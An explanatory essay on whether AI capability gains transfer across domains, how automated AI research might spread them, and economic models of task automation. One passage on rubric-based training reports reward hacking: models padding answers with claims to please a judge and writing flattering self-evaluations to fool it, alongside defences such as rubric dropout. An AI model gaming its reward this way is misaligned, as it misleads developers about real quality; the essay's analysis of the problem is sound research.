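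Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures seem more common than they are. And if a new task is too hard for every model, its uniformly low scores can't show whether gains in other domains transfer to it. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another, avoid much of this guesswork.

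The history of AI includes both narrow and broad gains in capability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that capabilities depend on training in each domain in how much developers now spend on data for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if training in one domain improved all the others, though they might still buy it if transfer were strong but incomplete.

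Even in the contingent world, capabilities can keep rising together as long as developers can pay for training in each domain. AI would probably get better at translating French contracts, because many companies want that, but it might not improve at all at a task that only a few dozen people do, such as dating medieval wax seals.

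## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Correlated benchmark scores cannot show whether training in one domain improves performance in another, but controlled experiments can.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the new task resembles the trained one, and far when the subject, tools or goals are different. If training on supply contracts makes a model better at translating leases, that is near transfer. If it also makes the model better at accounting, that is far transfer. There is no sharp line between them, but one ratio can measure both:

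transfer ratio = gain in the untrained domain ÷ gain in the trained domain

A negative ratio means that training in one domain did harm in the other.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a language model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Its success rate on 40 held-out office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of resolving issues in real software, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software tasks. The transfer ratio, the software gain divided by the office gain, is 5.8 ÷ 17.5, or 0.33. This ratio is rough because the model went from completing four office tasks to only 11. If it had completed nine after training, the ratio would have been 0.46.

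Suppose a model translates 40% of contracts acceptably and customers need 95%. If a third of every gain in programming carried over to translation, the model's success rate in programming would have to rise by 165 percentage points to close the gap, which is impossible because the rate can't exceed 100%. Transfer of this size can give a model a head start in a new domain, but reaching a high standard would still take training in that domain.

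The same method can work in many domains without training in one improving performance in another. AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn three games, but it trained a separate network for each, so practice at Go did not improve its chess. A general method saves engineers from inventing a new one for each domain, but the system still needs practice in each, which is a problem for tasks with few examples and no simulator.

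### Mathematics, by trial or by example

In the best-known controlled study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

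| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) The non-reasoning tests include following instructions and answering questions about a passage. Both methods taught the model mathematics, but training on worked solutions more than halved its non-reasoning score. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in over 20 existing models.

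For reinforcement learning, the transfer ratio from mathematics to other reasoning is about 0.8, but most of that comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The ratio for the other three tests is about 0.36. The low starting score on ACPBench looks doubtful, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3% for the same base model on that test. The 2025 figure of 10.7% may partly reflect how the model formatted its answers.

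Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it strengthens some of the model's own attempts, whereas imitation pulls the model towards another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less. Their measurements of internal representations are less convincing, because the shifts on non-reasoning tasks were similar: 36.9 units with reinforcement learning, which improved performance, and 38.2 with one set of worked solutions, which made it much worse.

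The October 2026 study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same mathematics data and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
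| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but had the opposite effects on Gemma. Averaged over all the tests in each subject, Qwen gained about 12 points in mathematics and 3 in programming, a programming-to-mathematics ratio of 0.23. Gemma gained only about two points in mathematics, so there was little improvement that could transfer to other domains.

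Training on worked solutions again did more harm, and both models scored zero on a science test afterwards. But the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and the training had led the models to reason at length. The zero scores may reflect unfinished answers rather than a loss of scientific knowledge.

### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their simplified mathematical model, training removes the strategies that it does not favour and keeps the others in their old proportions. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then

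*P*(favoured and works) / *P*(favoured)

with both probabilities taken from the model before training. Suppose a model approaches a tool-using task in three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the second works. If mathematics training favours the first two, the chance of success rises from 30% to 37.5%. If it favours the first and third, success falls to zero.

This explanation does not require the model to learn anything new, which fits Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Two results fit the explanation less well. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model, though it might have appeared with more attempts. The share of problems that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts also rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle that was not part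 of the training. But that share fell from 90% to 83% on a mathematics contest, where the base model was already strong.

### Which domains gain from outside training?

Training in other domains seems to help some domains much more than others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on one domain at a time, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do) improved little without training in that same domain.

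The researchers attribute this to the first group being common in pre-training data, so the model already has knowledge that almost any reasoning practice can bring out. This remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the pre-training data. Difficulty may also matter, because training in other domains improved scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones.

Training in mathematics can transfer poorly to zebra puzzles, in which a set of clues determines who lives in which house. Four models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored between 0.5% and 1.2% on these puzzles. Two models that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains, including such puzzles, scored 39% and 45%.

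Replacing a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones raised the score on a mathematics contest from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on all six domains together generally matched or beat training on the tested domain alone. The combined run used six times as much data in total but the same amount from each domain, so adding the other domains generally did not lower performance.

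### Working habits

The 2026 experiments with agents suggest that work habits may carry over better than knowledge of a subject. After the office training described above, the model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at software problems, up from 37.5%, and its changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues also compared individual attempts. In a library task, the original model extracted 44 books from a spreadsheet without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue. In a software task, it checked its new functions but not the code that still called the old ones. The trained model made the missing check in both tasks.

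An important weakness of the experiment is that, before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up good habits from them. The result also comes from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, the company that made the training tasks.

The same company found broad near transfer within programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the much larger Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On one, which requires complete software systems that take hours to build, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. On another, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A habit of checking the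 last few requirements can therefore let a model automate many tasks it would otherwise leave nearly finished.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports higher ratios for a different skill, predicting how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Training on command-line sessions alone raised prediction scores by 14.2 points on the command line, 11.5 in software engineering, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in calls to other software tools. The gains in the last three domains were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.35 times the command-line gain. Predicting what a command will do should help an agent, but these scores don't measure whether it completes the task.

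### When training does harm

Training an agent on one kind of task can make it worse at other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in text-based simulations. Training in a simulated online shop raised success there by 23.6 points but cut success at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. This is a transfer ratio of −0.64, meaning that the model lost 0.64 points at household tasks for each point it gained in the shop. In a second experiment, they trained a version of the model in each of four simulations and tested it in the other three, and all 12 results were worse than before training.

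The least harmful training came from a simulated science laboratory and from Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, so realism does not explain the differences. Both environments require long plans and give the agent a lot of information to sort through. Four environments are too few to establish the cause, but Liu and colleagues tested the effect of extra information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw. With this change, the agent trained in the shop completed 17.8% of household tasks instead of 10.8%.

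Training in one domain can harm performance in another by teaching the model a default strategy that is wrong there. *Gym-V* (2026) gives this explanation for the worst cases in its tests of visual tasks, where training on geometry carried over least. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that, in a small Qwen model, training on other domains interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. Mathematics and science were also among the domains that gained most from outside training in the six-domain study, so performance in them may be easier to change, for better or worse.

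Training a model on one task after another does not necessarily harm its performance on other tasks. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found only modest forgetting. The model improved at a puzzle about jugs before training on it, and improved again while training on later tasks. Varied training may protect a model from harm. Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks came from 27 categories, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent practised in one shop.

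### Training without an automatic check

If transfer is only partial, developers have to train directly on many kinds of work, including work that no program can score. To score that work, they often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each answer. For a contract translation, a rubric might give three points for preserving every obligation, two for consistent terms and one for natural English. A draft that meets the first and last criteria earns four of the six points, or a reward of 0.67.

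Simulated workplaces rely less on opinion because a program checks the work. In the office tasks, the model works with realistic files and services, and the program then inspects the results. The reward is the share of criteria met, so the model can learn from attempts that are only partly right. In Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks, the reward drops to zero if the model breaks any existing feature that the tests cover. Without this rule, the model could earn points for new features while damaging old ones.

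Some evidence suggests that rubric training carries over to new settings. Mehta and colleagues report that when their group earlier trained a model to follow expert-written constraints in single replies, its score for remembering instructions over a whole conversation rose by 22.1 points. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), training on open-ended tasks left other abilities intact, and a programming score rose slightly, from 25.8 to 28.0.

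The weakness of these methods is the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many attempts, but bias does not. If a judge gives long answers two extra points, a long answer worth five scores seven and beats a short one worth six, so training makes the model write longer answers.

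*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a rubric that put about 90% of its weight on whether an answer included certain statements, such as a fact about blood plasma in pregnancy. The model learned to include more claims, and its factual accuracy fell. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. A model trained this way to translate contracts might add explanations that create obligations nobody agreed to.

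Models have also written flattering evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, according to research cited in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on a medical test and 7% on a research test. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. With either method, developers still need a judge that played no part in the training, because without one they may report a large gain in a domain where the model has got worse.

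### Must specialists beat generalists?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that developers should build specialised systems because computing power and training data are limited and tasks can compete for capacity within one model. They point to AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict protein structures, and compare AI to biology, where an organism that can live in many habitats is rarely the best suited to any of them. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because a customer who can buy one system for both jobs has little reason to care how its parts are arranged.

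They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, all search methods do equally well when performance is averaged over all possible problems. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose that each of four clauses is either binding or not, and that a learner knows the answer for three. Two of the 16 possible sets of answers fit what the learner knows, and the fourth clause is binding in only one of them. If all 16 sets are equally likely, no method can predict the fourth answer better than a coin toss.

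Real contracts do have regularities. A clause that uses "shall" usually creates an obligation, and a learner that expects such patterns will do better than one that doesn't. The theorem also gives specialists no advantage until someone specifies which problems matter. Goldfeder and colleagues use it partly to object to definitions of AGI that require skill at every computable task, and that objection is fair. But the theorem does not show that one system can't do most of the work people pay for. Whether it can depends on how much those tasks have in common.

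Suppose that each of ten tasks takes 60 units of training in skills they all share and 40 in skills of its own. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist would need 460. A company that needs only one of the tasks should still train a specialist, which takes 100 units. The generalist would save no training if the tasks had no skills in common, and it would need more than the specialists if the tasks interfered with one another. The six-domain experiment favours the generalist, at least for small models and short training, and the shopping agent shows what a narrow specialist can lose.

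Demis Hassabis, who holds that brains are general learners, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues deny this, arguing that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions. But nearly all possible functions have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine to learn them. Their chess example is a better argument, because chess is full of patterns and people still play it badly compared with machines. Hassabis's position also has a weakness, because a forecast of automation depends on how much time, memory and data a learner needs.

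### Do people generalise better?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models generalise much worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student may win contests, but Sutskever expected a gifted student who had practised for only 100 hours to have the better career.

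The near-zero scores on zebra puzzles fit this view, since a person who is good at contest mathematics could surely solve some of them. But none of these experiments gave people the same training, and far transfer is often weak in people too. In 2017 the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found little sign that such training improved other abilities. People's clearest advantage may be their ability to learn a new task from a few examples, rather than any improvement at one task from practising another.

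In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. Their rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as a user's health or exam results, instead of a judge's opinion of an answer. An agent that kept learning on the job would need less transfer from other domains, because it could practise each task directly.

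Measurable outcomes can mislead, just as rubrics can. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust which outcomes are rewarded in training. That does not help when results take a long time to appear, as with contracts.

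## Could AI research done by machines spread gains to other domains?

Gains in programming could spread to other domains through AI research, even where direct transfer is weak. The transfer experiments suggest that training a model to program may do little to improve its legal translation. But a model that programs well can also do part of AI research, and faster research could supply the data, practice tasks and methods that each further domain needs.

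### How the indirect route would work

For a model to learn to translate French contracts in this way, roughly four things have to happen:

1. Machines do enough of the work of AI research to speed it up.
2. The faster research produces better training methods.
3. Somebody collects contracts, good translations and records of which clauses later caused disputes, and turns them into training tasks.
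4. The tasks come with a check that rewards accurate translation and not just whatever impresses the checker.

The first step can fail if the remaining human work slows down the whole process. If machines did 80% of the research instantly and people still had to do the other 20%, research would go only five times as fast. The second step needs computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips would not automatically grow with the number of ideas. Machines could test more ideas on small models, but the benefits of some methods appear only in large ones.

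The third step depends on institutions outside the AI company. Faster work at the company will not make a French court rule sooner on an ambiguous clause, and law firms keep many of their documents confidential. Better methods might reduce the number of examples needed. In the fourth step, a machine could write the check, but if it misunderstands a legal term, the check will contain the same error and training will reward it.

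Cheaper research would matter most for domains with few users. Suppose that developing a model that dates medieval wax seals costs $2 million in researchers' time, far more than its few dozen users would pay. If machines cut that to $20,000, an archive might pay for the model, though someone would still have to photograph the seals.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the first two steps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

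METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

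Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

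METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, so most of this work is not automated.

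Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

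METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

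### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress probably requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Researchers can speed up only the growth in efficiency. To find better methods they need both labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter equally. If AI makes researchers *u* times as fast while experiment compute grows as before, efficiency then grows √*u* times as fast. Her reasoning amounts to

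*G* = (1 − *s*) + *s*√*u*

where *G* is the speed-up in overall progress and *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. If *s* is one half, researchers have to work nine times as fast to double overall progress. Making them twice as fast speeds up progress by only about 20%.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI, though she calls this very uncertain. She also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation starts from one year of data on well-specified tasks, and progress could stall at any of the four steps.

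A tenfold speed-up is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, where they estimated the gain from the newest internal model at about 12 times. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

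Other estimates are lower or allow a wide range. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good and concise as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

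### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data from real work shows that AI systems are much weaker than benchmarks suggest. His November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI agents. These figures are the basis for the estimates mentioned earlier, that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

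Benchmark-based estimates of these lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's times, as Naam points out, are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Even a full factor of ten would leave the estimates three to four times as long as the companies' figures.

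OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration*, the source of some of these figures, seems more encouraging. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

These results are more consistent than they seem. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, the October figures imply a 50% success rate on tasks of a little over two hours and an 80% rate on tasks of about 16 minutes. The March figures imply about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. The length of task that agents complete half the time would have more than doubled, while the length they complete 80% of the time would have barely changed. These estimates are rough because they rest on two data points for each month and 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in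 either group. But they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% length grew slowly at OpenAI between June and October.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of research work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Research work at OpenAI | Tasks agents completed on their own |
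|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Some of these differences may come from task length rather than the kind of work. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could explain part of the improvement since March. Even so, the 29% counts against the indirect route, because a model can't practise in a new domain without training environments for it.

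In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, claimed that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true, since a system may be able to complete some long tasks without doing so reliably.

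### How far the evidence conflicts

METR estimated how fast scores are rising, while Naam looked mainly at how long a task agents can reliably complete. Performance can be low and still improve quickly. The two analyses also cover different companies, and METR's estimate relies partly on Anthropic models that nobody outside the company can use.

The evidence conflicts on how much agents help researchers. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks and a researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the researcher finishes these tasks at most 1.9 times as fast if checking takes no time, and about 1.5 times as fast if each check takes 20 minutes.

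OpenAI's survey of its research staff suggests a similar gain. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. Agents may add more by doing work that nobody would otherwise have done, but these figures offer little evidence of a ninefold or tenfold speed-up.

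In Cotra's formula, speeding up researchers' work by a factor of 1.7 would make overall progress about 15% faster. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster. The two percentages may be close by chance, because the two versions of the index differ and the periods overlap, but neither suggests that the pace of progress at OpenAI has doubled.

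Anthropic's researchers may be getting much more help than OpenAI's. Labour may also matter more than Cotra assumes, or something besides AI may have caused much of Anthropic's acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano lean towards the last explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, though they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals.

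METR's finding about training compute does not refute Imas and Garicano, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. The two explanations may also overlap. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. An economist could count this use as a rising input, while METR could count the resulting research as AI's contribution.

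### Has progress sped up outside easily checked tasks?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure what the acceleration means for broader or vaguer ones. It warns that the index may overstate the speed-up because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers. The index could also understate the speed-up, METR says, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

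There is some evidence of rapid progress on vaguer programming tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures are unaudited, and even a vague programming task usually produces something a person can run and test.

The sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of broad gains, because many of its freelance projects are creative and people judge the results. But the index began in October 2025, the same month that METR's period of faster progress began, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The workers' ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected cover no model released after August 2025, so they end before that period. Machines have improved at work that is hard to check, but neither data set can show whether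 that improvement has accelerated.

Machines still seem weak at the parts of AI research that would extend gains to new domains. They failed to design useful evaluations for METR, and a domain without automatic checks needs good evaluations before anyone can train a model in it. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

OpenAI researchers described a similar divide when asked where the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. Pre-training has a clear automatic measure of success,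 because a better method lowers prediction error. A model would learn to translate contracts well mostly in the later stages of training.

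## How does the range of automatable tasks grow as capability grows?

Faster AI research would make machines more capable, but how many more tasks they could then do depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. If most are only slightly too hard for current machines, a small gain in capability could let machines do much of the world's work. If their difficulty varies enormously, the same gain would add only a few tasks. Economists have a simple model of this relationship, and AI forecasters have tried to estimate its parameters.

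### The task frontier

Suppose we rank all tasks by the capability a machine needs to do them, and number them evenly from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Machines can do every task below some frontier *I*, and only people can do the rest. If *I* is 0.3, machines can do the easiest 30% of tasks.

A firm will use a machine only if each accepted result costs less than a person's. Suppose that machines lose their cost advantage as tasks get harder, so that they are cheaper only below another point, *J*. The share of tasks that machines actually do is then

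min(*I*, *J*)

If *I* is 0.3 and *J* is 0.2, machines do 20% of tasks, and people still do another 10% that machines could do, but at a higher cost than people. Machines would do more tasks if they became cheaper, but not if they only became more capable.

The cost condition goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), in which firms can replace labour with machines but do so only where wages are high enough to make the machines worth buying. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, puts tasks on a line like this one, and the lower of the two points determines which tasks machines do. It also adds new tasks at the top of the line, which at first only people can do.

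### Does task complexity have an upper limit?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) connect the frontier to computing power. They measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to perform it. Adding a column of figures needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. They also divide work into much smaller tasks than O*NET does. O*NET treats teaching economics as one task, but they split it into many, such as recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions.

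They assume that the frontier *C*, the most computation that machines can devote to a task, grows exponentially. The share of tasks left for people then depends on how tasks vary in complexity. If complexity has an upper limit *C*<sub>max</sub>, and tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale below it,

share left = 1 − log *C* / log *C*<sub>max</sub>

Each tenfold increase in computation automates the same number of percentage points until nothing is left. If complexity has no upper limit but a long tail of ever harder tasks,

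share left = *C*<sup>−λ</sup>

Each tenfold increase in capability now makes the same fraction of the remaining tasks automatable, so some tasks always remain. The number λ (lambda) determines that fraction.

In Korinek and Suh's two scenarios with an upper limit on task complexity, full automation arrives in 20 years in one and five in the other. They assumed these timelines based on a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They also combine the cases with and without a limit, so that a burst of automation leaves people with a long tail of tasks, such as those reserved for them for legal or cultural reasons. In a later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios.

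The human brain has finite computing power, so no task that people do can need an infinite amount. This is a good argument for an upper limit on the computation needed to perform a task, but learning to perform it may take far more. The limit may also be so high that progress looks like the long-tail case for decades.

### Four tenfold increases

Suppose machines can do 20% of tasks and effective compute then grows tenfold four times. The table compares the case where the other 80% of tasks are spread evenly with the case where they have a long tail.

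| Tenfold increases | Tasks left, even spread | Tasks left, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% |

Each increase in capability automates another 20 percentage points of tasks with the even spread, and about 44% of the remaining tasks with the long tail, which corresponds to a λ of one quarter.

Automation is ahead in the long-tail case for most of the process. After one increase in capability, machines can do 55% of tasks, compared with 40% in the other case. But they need almost eight increases to reach 99% and almost twelve to reach 99.9%, so rapid early progress is poor evidence that the last tasks will soon be automated.

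Fitting a curve to past results may not help much, because the logistic curves that researchers usually fit to success rates approach 100% but never reach it, whatever the data.

### Davidson's gap

The four tenfold increases come from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He asked how much effective compute would have to increase to go from training AI that can "readily" perform 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and includes the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's understanding of what he sees.

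His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four tenfold increases, but he considers anything from about one to about eight plausible. In his central case, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10<sup>32</sup> operations of training and 100% at 10<sup>36</sup>, measured with 2020 algorithms. The evidence behind the gap is indirect:

| Evidence | Implied gap, in tenfold increases |
|---|---|
| The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap takes two such improvements | About 5 |
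| Larger brains go with higher IQ, and a brain ten times as large might be enough to cross the gap | About 2 |
| Tasks that take a month may need far longer training examples than tasks that take seconds | More than 5 |
| Firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, so useful partial automation may come late | Smaller |
| He doubted that 10<sup>27</sup> operations would be enough for 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |

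Davidson calls the brain calculation a heroic extrapolation, and the GPT comparison relies on his impression of two models. He also describes the 20% starting point as "fairly arbitrary". The range matters a great deal. If tasks are spread evenly across the gap, a gap of one tenfold increase means that the remaining 80 percentage points are automated at once, while a gap of eight means that each tenfold increase automates ten.

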